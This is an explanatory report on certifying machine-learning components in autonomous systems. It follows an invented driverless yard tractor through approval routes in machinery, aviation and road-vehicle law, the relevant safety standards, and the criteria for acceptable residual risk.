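# Certifying autonomous systems that use machine learning: explanations, residual risk and reapproval after change

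## What certification requires and why learned systems do not fit it

In certification, an independent body examines a product and gives written assurance that it meets stated requirements. Aircraft, trains and industrial machines have long been certified in some form, and certification expanded to include software as computers took over braking, steering and signalling. The methods for certifying software assume that engineers write down what a program must do and programmers then write the program line by line to do it, which used to be a safe assumption.

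That assumption does not hold for machine learning. To build a program that recognises people in pictures, an engineer collects thousands of pictures, marks the people in them, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the marks. The result is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Vehicles, aircraft and other machines increasingly depend on learned components for tasks that are hard to write rules for, especially vision.

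### What a certificate states

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, distinguishes several terms that are often confused in everyday speech. *Conformity assessment* is the work of showing whether something fulfils specified requirements by testing it, inspecting it, auditing its maker and reviewing the results. If the reviewer's decision is favourable, a statement of conformity is issued. The statement is a *declaration* if the manufacturer issues it about its own product, and a *certification* if it comes from a third party that is independent of the manufacturer and has no interest of its own in using the product. Writing the requirements is a separate job. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, according to its public web page, also titled *Conformity assessment*.

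Government authorities do not fit this scheme neatly. ISO/IEC lists regulators among the parties with a user interest, because they act for consumers and the public, yet an aviation authority's approval is usually called certification. Here, *certifier* means either the authority or the independent body, and *applicant* means the organisation seeking approval.

A certificate records that someone has demonstrated, within a stated scope, that a product fulfils the requirements. It does not mean that the product can do no harm, and according to ISO/IEC it gives no legal guarantee by itself. The issuing body can repeat its checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

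Certification depends on a larger body of work called *assurance*. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines safety assurance as all the activities and documents that justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable. The applicant does most of this work, often over years. The certifier assesses it, and the certificate records the outcome.

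Industries divide these roles differently, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a working group of French aerospace, rail and car engineers. Aviation authorities approve airborne equipment against published specifications. In European rail, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety argument before the authority considers approval. Each car model needs approval as a whole, but individual pieces of equipment are not certified separately, and manufacturers adopt the main standard for electronic safety voluntarily.

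### The yard tractor

The example throughout is an invented driverless tractor that tows trailers between the gate and the loading docks of a freight yard where people also walk. A neural network finds the people in each picture from a forward-facing camera, and a conventional program slows or stops the tractor when one of them is in its path. A laser scanner on the front bumper, which has no learned part, sweeps a beam across the ground ahead and cuts the drive when anything enters a fixed zone.

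The scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so its zone has to be short. A longer zone would keep the tractor stopped for much of the day. The network therefore acts first, at a distance, and the scanner is the last defence. The tractor is hypothetical, and all its numbers are illustrative.

The applicant asks for approval to operate the tractor in only one fenced yard, by day or under floodlights, without snow, at no more than 15 km/h (illustrative). Engineers call such a set of conditions the *operational design domain*, or ODD. Even within the ODD, with the network, scanner, fence and speed limit all in place, there is some chance that the tractor will hit somebody. The risk that remains after all protective measures is the *residual risk*. A certifier who approves the tractor accepts this risk.

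### From hazard to tested code

Conventional approval begins with hazards. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets out the steps, which its publisher, the IEC (2022), illustrates with a pressure vessel. A hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do, such as open a valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A risk assessment determines how dependably it must do so. If the vessel would otherwise kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 extends the expected interval to 800 years. The standard sorts these factors into four *safety integrity levels*, each covering a factor of ten. Level 1 covers reductions of 10 to 100 times, and level 4 covers reductions of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

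The applicant's next step depends on how the function could fail. Hardware wears out at random, so a manufacturer can run many valves, count the failures and calculate a rate. The standard sets numerical targets for that rate. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, reproduces the table for random hardware failures, which puts the level 4 target between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A mistake in the specification or the code, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it, so testing many identical units reveals nothing about it that testing one would not. Engineers call such failures *systematic* and counter them with a process of written requirements, reviews, tests and control of changes, all of which become stricter as the integrity level rises.

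A British study of 34 control-system incidents, cited by the IEC, shows how much the process matters. Faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% of the incidents, and changes after commissioning in another 20%. Design and implementation, where programming errors occur, accounted for 15%. The sample is small and limited to chemical plants and machinery, but the two leading causes are both areas where learned components are weak.

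Aviation applies the same reasoning to software through a document called DO-178C. It grades software from Level A, where a malfunction could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to Level E, which has no objectives. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C relies on but never states. At Level D, the applicant mainly has to show that the software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements that the aircraft system places on software, and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. Level C adds a layer of low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. At Level B, independent people must also confirm many of the results. The applicant keeps trace records at every layer so that a reviewer can follow a requirement to the code and a piece of code back to the reason it exists.

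Tests must exercise the code as well as the requirements. *Structural coverage* measures how much of the program the tests have run. At Level B, the tests must produce every outcome of every decision in the code. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own (modified condition/decision coverage). Code that no requirements-based test reaches is either untested or implements no requirement.

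All of this establishes that software is correct, not that it is safe. Holloway and Graydon point out that safety follows from correctness only because a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. They also found that DO-178C seldom explains why meeting its objectives is enough. The committee members who drafted it largely agreed on the objectives but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about the reasons for them. The missing explanation matters little while every objective applies. It becomes a problem when an applicant cannot meet an objective and must offer a substitute, because no text states what the substitute has to achieve.

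### Where the chain breaks

For the yard tractor, the top of the chain is still straightforward, because the hazard is plain and so is the safety function, which is to stop before reaching a person. The next level down has to specify what a person looks like to a camera. Nobody can write that as a list of rules about pixels, which is why the applicant trained a network. The training pictures take the place of those rules, and Delseny and colleagues suggest treating the data as detailed requirements for the component. Gaps in such requirements are harder to notice than gaps in a written specification. If nobody photographed a worker in a hooded raincoat carrying a ladder, nothing in the 100,000 pictures (illustrative) would show a reviewer that the case is missing. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that programmers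 write rules deductively while training produces them inductively, so the specification now has to cover the data and the learning process too.

The FAA writes that a network may hold thousands of weights that perform basic arithmetic, and that no one can trace them to higher-level requirements. The applicant can still use conventional methods to show that the tractor's computer multiplies and adds exactly as the definition of the trained network prescribes. This is useful, but it does not show whether the network detects people. The FAA also doubts that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component can always be identified in advance, which weakens the standard technique of listing each way a part can fail and working out the consequences.

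Structural coverage is almost worthless for a neural network. The code that runs the network consists largely of a few loops of multiplication and addition that process every picture, so a test with a single photograph of an empty yard can execute nearly all of it. How the network distinguishes one picture from another depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

The size of the input space limits testing by example. A greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades each, can take 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ different forms, a number with about 740,000 digits. Most of these are noise, but there are still far too many recognisable yard scenes to test them all. Testers of ordinary software deal with this by dividing the inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups in which testing one input is enough to cover the rest. Delseny and colleagues single out how to define such classes for a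 neural network as an unsolved research problem. Without them, a passed test provides little evidence about how the network will handle other inputs.

A network that classifies one picture correctly may still misclassify a nearly identical one. A classifier is *locally robust* at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x′ within a small distance δ of x (‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ). Trained networks can lack this property, so a change too slight for a human to see can make a network that had detected a person label that person as background. Ordinary programs also have sharp boundaries, such as a pressure threshold, but a programmer chose them and a tester knows to probe both sides.

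Retraining a network makes it hard to tell which tests to repeat. In ordinary software, a programmer corrects a fault by editing specific lines, and the trace records show which tests to run again. But if the applicant seeking certification for the tractor adds pictures of hooded raincoats to the training data and retrains the network, any of the weights may change. The network may learn to detect raincoats but become worse at detecting cyclists, and the number of such unintended changes is unknown.

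Learned systems also do not fit neatly into the division between random and systematic failures. The network can miss a person even when the hardware is working and the code is correct. The miss is systematic because the same image will produce it every time, but it looks random in the yard because chance decides which scenes the tractor encounters. An applicant can therefore give a rate of misses, as with valves, but that rate depends on the yard as well as the network.

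These difficulties do not prove that certification is impossible, and certifiers have already accepted components that were hard to certify by the usual methods. Delseny and colleagues examine three precedents. Aircraft estimate their position with Kalman filters, statistical procedures whose results depend on measured data. Approval rests on a standard for that one function with prescribed tests, but the filter has few inputs and contains a physical model of the motion it estimates. Engineers also use statistics to estimate the longest time a program can take to run on a complex processor, but they support the estimate with analysis of the hardware and software and do not treat the processor strictly as a black box. Finally, aircraft carry commercial processors too complex for anyone outside the manufacturer to inspect fully. Confidence in these processors comes partly from wide use over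 many years and from published lists of known defects, which a detector made for one freight yard will not have. The precedents show that tracing every line of code is one of several ways to establish confidence. The FAA similarly expects its existing regulations, which require that equipment perform its intended function and that failures be tolerable, to be adequate for learned components, but it finds the guidance on how to show compliance inadequate.

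### Frozen models, monitors and assurance cases

Most work on certifying machine learning excludes the hardest case, systems that keep learning in service. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which is trained before approval and then stays fixed in operation, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in use. A certifier can examine a fixed model, but a model that learns in service may soon differ from the version that passed the tests. The assurance would therefore have to cover the learning mechanism itself, including the possibility that it makes the system worse. The FAA treats assurance of learning AI as a research topic. Delseny and colleagues likewise consider only training that finishes before the system enters service.

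The tractor's detector is frozen in this sense. The applicant may still improve it by recording pictures in the yard, retraining in the office and submitting a new version, but each version needs assurance before it runs, and the cost of that assurance limits how often the detector can be updated. Changes in the yard, such as new uniforms or a rebuilt dock, can make the evidence out of date even though the weights have not changed.

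Designers can also limit how much depends on the network. Delseny and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty with the risk allowed for the whole system. If the model errs far more often than the system can tolerate, stricter coding does not help, and the designer has to add an independent safeguard, such as the laser scanner on the tractor. Another safeguard is a *run-time monitor*, a separate function that checks the learned component's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response, such as stopping the tractor when the camera picture is too dark to use.

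Robotics researchers have tried monitors on whole systems as well as on learned parts. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated warehouse where a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator. They also describe a robot arm for catching space debris, on which monitors detected faults the researchers had injected. Trials on physical hardware then exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed to be met in simulation. Farrell and colleagues still consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

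No checklist yet covers a machine like the tractor, so the applicant has to explain why its evidence is sufficient. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the claim concerns safety. Holloway and Graydon regard it as a way to document what engineers already do so that others can examine the reasoning critically. Applicants could leave much of that reasoning implicit in the standard for conventional software, but they have to write it out for a learned component because no committee has yet made a judgement that the certifier can adopt.

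The certifier of the yard tractor then faces three questions. What explanation of the network's behaviour can a certifier use, given that nobody can interpret the weights? How much risk remains with the network, the scanner and the monitors in place, and what evidence supports that estimate? When the applicant retrains the detector, how much of the accepted case remains valid, and what must the applicant redo?

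## Choosing the approval route

Where a machine will work largely determines who approves it. The yard tractor in the example runs on fenced private ground in the European Union, so it counts as machinery. If the applicant wanted it to cross a public road to a second depot, it would need approval as a road vehicle. A drone carrying the same camera and network would go to an aviation authority for approval. These fields differ in who decides and in how much written guidance they have on learned components.

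### Machinery

Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, makers of most machines can assess their own product, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark that allows its sale. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Paul Newman, the head of the British company Oxa, said in an interview for *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) that makers will then no longer be able to self-declare machinery that relies on machine learning for safety functions. A *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, will have to assess it first.

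The regulation's own list of products that need a notified body is worded more narrowly. It covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A lawyer could argue that a frozen network does not evolve and so falls outside the list. The argument has little engineering merit, because a frozen network is as opaque as one that keeps learning and depends as heavily on its data. An applicant who relied on it and was wrong might have to take the tractor off the market, so the notified body is the safer choice.

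The tractor's design also affects the route. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets special duties for AI that serves as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July, specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to improve efficiency or performance.

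The yard tractor could fall on either side of this line. Suppose the scanner's zone reaches 3 metres ahead, the tractor takes 0.3 seconds to react, and it brakes at 2 m/s² (all illustrative). At 15 km/h, or 4.17 m/s, it needs this distance to stop:

4.17 × 0.3 + 4.17² / (2 × 2) ≈ 5.6 m

With the scanner alone, the tractor would hit a person standing in its path. The network has to detect that person earlier, so its purpose is safety. At 10 km/h the same formula gives 2.8 metres, which fits inside the zone. An applicant who accepted the lower speed could keep the network out of the safety function and argue that it only prevents abrupt stops. The applicant in the example wants 15 km/h and therefore goes to a notified body.

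Legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists directly, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For machinery, the European Union chose to work through the sector's own law, so the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational risk body, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle face one conformity assessment instead of two. How well this works will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

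For about eighteen months, then, notified bodies will assess learned safety functions before the AI-specific requirements apply. EUROGIP reports that there is also no *harmonised standard* for AI under the Machinery Regulation. If a product follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The law lets makers use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but those are behind schedule too. In the meantime, the tractor's applicant has to use its own evidence to show that it meets general health and safety requirements, and two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

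### The Oxa certificate

One real product has already taken this route. In December 2026 Oxa announced that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified its driverless terminal tractor, which tows trailers around ports and logistics yards, much like the invented one. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD certified it as autonomous mobile machinery under the new regulation, six weeks before the regulation applies. TÜV SÜD told Browning that it had never before certified machinery in which AI performs safety functions.

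The assessment covered the tractor's safety architecture, including how it uses AI to perceive its surroundings and avoid collisions, and its protection against corruption and cyberattack. The certificate applies to one specified configuration. Oxa itself signs the declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the whole vehicle, not just its driving software. Business Quarter adds that each operator must still assess the workplace risks at its own site. The certificate therefore does not establish that the tractor is suitable for a particular yard, with its own blind corners and shift changes.

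The published accounts leave out most of what another applicant would want to know. Neither Business Quarter nor Browning gives the rate at which the system misses people, the risk that TÜV SÜD accepted, or the speeds and weather that the certificate covers. They also do not mention which standards TÜV SÜD applied to the learned components, or whether a conventional sensor backs them up. Certifying a network requires much less confidence in it when an independent scanner backs it up than when it works alone. Michael Hurwitz of PA Consulting told Browning that the certification route could be a template for others. The certificate shows that a notified body is willing to certify such a machine, but other applicants cannot copy the argument for certification without seeing it.

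The word "certified" also needs care. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported in July that Fernride, a company in Munich, had received the first TÜV SÜD certification of an autonomous terminal tractor under the old directive. The tractors were moving to driverless operation at a port near Tallinn, with approval from the Estonian Transport Administration. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept that prepared the way for further steps towards CE conformity. A sound concept is not enough to show that a finished machine with a trained network in it is safe. A buyer who reads that a driverless tractor is certified should ask for the certificate and check what it covers.

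### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a detailed framework for learned components, although much of it is still guidance or proposal. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels according to how the system and a person share the work:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions.
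- **Level 1:** it assists a person who analyses or decides.
- **Level 2:** it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels describe the human role and are separate from DO-178C's levels A to E. A driverless tractor would be at Level 3 even if it could cause only minor damage.

EASA published its draft rules for comment on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It wrote them in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which apply to aviation through the sector's own law, as they do to machinery. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

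The agency is developing its guidance in a separate concept paper. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on learning assurance and explanations. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), from June 2026, was open for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Applicants can use the paper to anticipate what EASA is likely to ask, but it is not binding.

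Engineers also need a standard detailed enough for daily work, as DO-178C is for conventional software. A joint committee set up in 2019 by the standards organisations EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, is writing one under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee planned to publish in June 2026, according to its slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In December 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

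According to the slides, the draft standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. It also stops at assurance level C, so an applicant cannot use it for a function that the hazard assessment shows to need level A or B. The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also reflects an open research question about what additional evidence on data, training and testing would justify relying on a learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, since the extra layers and checks that DO-178C adds for critical code have no obvious equivalent for a neural network.

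The tractor's frozen, supervised detector would be within this scope, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning would not. EASA's concept paper therefore covers more than the standard that applicants would use to follow it. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

EASA suggests that authorities ask for a description of the system before they discuss detailed approval routes. An applicant should be able to state the intended function, the limits of operation, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring after deployment. The authority can then ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the evidence covers edge cases, and what the system should never do. It also has to decide which evidence it can review itself and which needs independent assessment. The same questions apply to the yard tractor.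 EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the AI. For example, a software tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its output.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard than EASA's. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the EASA proposal, the association rejects "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, and says that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control or understanding. Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks, because nobody can follow their processing weight by weight. EASA asks for explanations that fit the safety and operational context, which could allow a network that the applicant can describe and test well but does not fully understand.

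In the United States, the FAA's guidance on compliance is still incomplete, so applicants agree with the agency on what evidence to provide for each project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, still finds uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems with confidence, but it does not state FAA policy.

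### Road vehicles

Most of the world's large car markets use *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving. The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its organisation manages safety competently, present a safety case, pass tests, and monitor its vehicles after sale. A national authority grants the approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise it. Governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation could not take effect before the last days of 2026.

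The EU has had its own rules since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) describes Regulation 2022/1426 as Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving systems. Eriksson finds that it departs from older vehicle regulation by limiting approval to an operational design domain, testing how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen traffic scenarios rather than how particular components work, and relying more on road testing and on surveillance after sale. A manufacturer can therefore gain approval without explaining its network, provided the vehicle behaves well.

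Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise vehicles as self-driving, and a Statement of Safety Principles will set out how safe they have to be. That statement is still a draft, so an applicant can prepare for the British route but cannot complete it.

In the United States, vehicles do not need approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which ISO/IEC would call a declaration. Those standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether software can drive. The federal road safety agency can investigate defects and order recalls after sale, and some states require permits for driverless operation. A manufacturer can therefore get vehicles on the road quickly, but it must decide what evidence is enough, and outsiders may not see that evidence until something has gone wrong.

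| Route | Who decides | Main evidence | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | Notified body assesses; manufacturer declares | Safety architecture, learned safety functions, protection against corruption | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU aviation | EASA | Safety assessment, learning assurance, human role, monitoring plan | NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 are proposals |
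| US aviation | FAA | Evidence agreed for each project | Existing regulations; guidance incomplete |
| UN road regulation | National approval authority | Safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Scenario tests, road tests, surveillance after sale | In force |
| Britain | Government | Evidence judged against the safety principles | Principles in draft |
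| US road vehicles | Manufacturer | Its own evidence of meeting federal standards | In force |

### Is staged approval an experiment on the public?

Eriksson thinks the European road rules have changed what approval means. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why outsiders cannot see into an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the skill to read it, and learned models are too complex for human reasoning. He adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only when the vehicle meets other people in an open environment, so no laboratory can reveal it in advance. In his view, regulators have responded by no longer separating testing from deployment, so approval never resolves the uncertainty. Authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after sale, which makes the public subjects in an open-ended experiment.

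Regulators have a reasonable case for proceeding in stages. Longer laboratory testing will not expose behaviour that appears only in real traffic, but a small deployment within tight limits may expose it while keeping any harm tolerable. Waiting can also do harm, because some AI applications reduce existing risks, as EASA points out. The standards committee similarly defends its draft as incremental and cautious. The EU is extending the idea to other products. Under the July amendment, member states may allow real-world tests of AI in machinery and aircraft so that makers can check conformity before approval. According to the recitals, a state that does so must first set detailed requirements and notify the Commission of them.

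This case answers only half of Eriksson's criticism. He is right that scenario tests leave some uncertainty, but so does every certificate, including those for conventional brakes. Automated vehicles differ in how much uncertainty remains on the day of approval and in who bears it. Pedestrians near a driverless car have not agreed to the risk and may not know that the approval is provisional. Workers in the fenced yard are in a better position, since their employer can train them, tell them how the tractor behaves, and stop it. Staged approval is hard to distinguish from selling an unfinished product unless the certifier fixes in advance how large each stage may be, what the applicant must measure during it, and which result would end it.

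### What the standards add

The law in each field states what an applicant must achieve, usually in broad terms. Technical standards fill in the detail, and the four that matter most for learned components set quite different kinds of requirements.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the applicant to produce a safety case, which is an argument that the product is safe. It has long lists of topics and pitfalls that the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving and does not prescribe how engineers should develop the system. The lists help a certifier see what an applicant has left out. For example, if an applicant has not considered how people will behave around the tractor once they are used to it, the applicant must explain why.

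ISO 21448 mainly requires a process for dealing with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, which earlier car safety standards largely left out. A typical example is a network that misses a worker in a hooded raincoat even though its hardware is working. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. The standard does not give a number for acceptable risk, so engineers justify a criterion beforehand and stop when the remaining risk meets it.

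ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both this thinking and that of the older car safety standards to AI components in road vehicles. It requires a process that covers the data as well as the model, safety requirements for the trained component, and an argument, supported by evidence, that the component meets them. It comes closest to combining all three kinds of demand, but an assessor still has to judge whether a given data set or error rate is good enough.

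ISO/IEC TS 22440 applies across industries. It connects AI to the functional safety methods of IEC 61508 and builds on the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies an AI component by what it does in the system and by how far existing safety methods can handle its technology. The requirements for process and for the component's properties depend on this classification. For example, a neural network that performs a safety function needs much stronger measures than one used only in an engineer's office.

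For the tractor, TS 22440 is the most natural starting point, because industrial machinery already uses IEC 61508 and related standards. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are formally for road vehicles, but the applicant can still use their methods for finding dangerous scenes and controlling data. UL 4600 can serve as a checklist for the argument that connects the evidence. None of these documents gives the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The applicant should therefore agree the combination with the notified body before collecting evidence, because if the body rejects the method a year later, it may also reject the data.

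## Setting the acceptable residual risk

Before collecting evidence, the applicant and the notified body must also agree how much residual risk the tractor may pose, because the standards largely leave that figure to them. Engineers define *risk* as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a *risk acceptance criterion* sets how much risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of the vocabulary of safety standards, treats acceptable, tolerable and reasonable risk as synonyms. It also notes that an automated vehicle in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves as specified, so a criterion of zero risk would rule out every such vehicle.

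### Five criteria

Certifiers of large aircraft use fixed failure rates. A system failure that would be catastrophic may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). This limit comes from old accident records, which showed about one serious airliner accident per million hours, with about a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. That made about one system-caused accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided this rate equally among them, giving one in a billion hours for each. A fixed rate gives applicants an exact target, but the 100 was only a round guess, and someone still has to judge which failures count as catastrophic.

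Burton and McDermid (2023) report in *Closing the gaps* that the EU has mentioned a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour for automated driving. They doubt that one rate is enough, because road conditions vary so much that results from one setting are a poor guide to another, and because both the vehicle and its surroundings keep changing. They want separate criteria for different kinds of scenario.

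The main criterion in Britain is that risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), as Koopman and Widen note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). An organisation has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Assessors often combine this with fixed limits. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes criteria with a band in which a hazard is acceptable only if the risk is also as low as reasonably practicable. Under ALARP, an applicant whose tractor already met its numerical target would still struggle to justify leaving out a cheap second camera that halved the number of people the system failed to detect. Those applying the criterion must still judge what an avoided injury is worth and when a cost becomes disproportionate.

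When one system replaces another, engineers can require the new one to be at least as safe. This criterion is known in French as *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good", and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists it among the criteria widely used outside road transport. Applying it requires data on the old system. Suppose, for illustration, that tractors with human drivers have one serious collision per 300,000 hours in similar yards. An applicant might promise one per million hours, the target in this example, to allow for errors in those records. Choosing the comparison requires judgement, and the word "overall" allows a designer to offset a worse result in one respect with a better one in another.

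Road regulators compare automated vehicles with human drivers. A German ethics commission made this idea influential in 2017 when it said that automated vehicles should cause less harm than human driving, a condition now called a *positive risk balance*. The University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* explains that the vehicle may do slightly worse than a person in some situations as long as the overall balance is positive. UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

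Someone then has to define the competent driver. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, as Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) report in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless cars for about 30 years, objects that this model reacts only once the conflict is visible, whereas a careful person would already have slowed down near a crowd.

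Comparisons with actual drivers also require care. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a vehicle that keeps to the safest roads can look safer than the average driver without driving any better. They also cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that the public might tolerate a vehicle four or five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe.

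The United States and the EU mainly use *absence of unreasonable risk* as their criterion. The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves almost everything to judgement. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), carmakers in practice examine hazards one at a time and reduce each until it seems reasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks, although UL 4600 strongly recommends it. A car can therefore pass with many small risks whose total would be unacceptable. In Koopman's example, every car in a city drives like an 18-year-old. A regulator might find no specific defect to recall, even though the roads could be more dangerous than before.

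Regulators can close that gap by combining criteria. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN regulation requires both the absence of unreasonable risk and the performance of a competent driver. Earlier UN and EU rules also combined the two, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that those rules do not make clear how a manufacturer should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

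### Finding the hazards

A target means little until the applicant has defined the ODD, because the same tractor would be more dangerous in a busier yard or in snow. The next step is to find what could go wrong inside it. Engineers have several methods for this, and they start from different ends:

- *Failure modes and effects analysis* starts from the parts. If the camera lens fogs up, what does the tractor do?
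- *Fault tree analysis* starts from the collision and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.
- *System-theoretic process analysis* treats an accident as a failure of control. It asks when a command such as "drive on" would be dangerous even though every part works.

Learned components make the last question important. ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that makes a system without faults behave dangerously a *triggering condition*. The standard divides scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the tractor, the four areas might look like this:

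| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A worker in a bright vest crosses in daylight and the tractor stops | Low sun dazzles the camera and the network misses a worker |
| **Unknown** | A worker pushes an unfamiliar type of cart, which the network happens to handle | A mechanic lies half under a trailer, a posture nobody thought to test |

The entries in the bottom row can only illustrate unknown scenarios, because writing a scenario down makes it known. Engineers might handle the low sun by fitting a second camera facing another way, or by narrowing the ODD so that the tractor stops at those times. They also have to argue that few enough unknown unsafe scenarios remain, but Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on how to choose that number.

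The unknown hazards may also form a *heavy tail*, a large number of hazards that are each very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the yard has 1,000 unknown hazards, each of which would cause a serious collision once in 100 million hours. Together they would cause one serious collision per 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate. Finding and fixing 50 of them would remove only 5% of that risk. Koopman and Widen therefore question the assumption in ISO 21448 that a developer can identify enough hazards before deployment.

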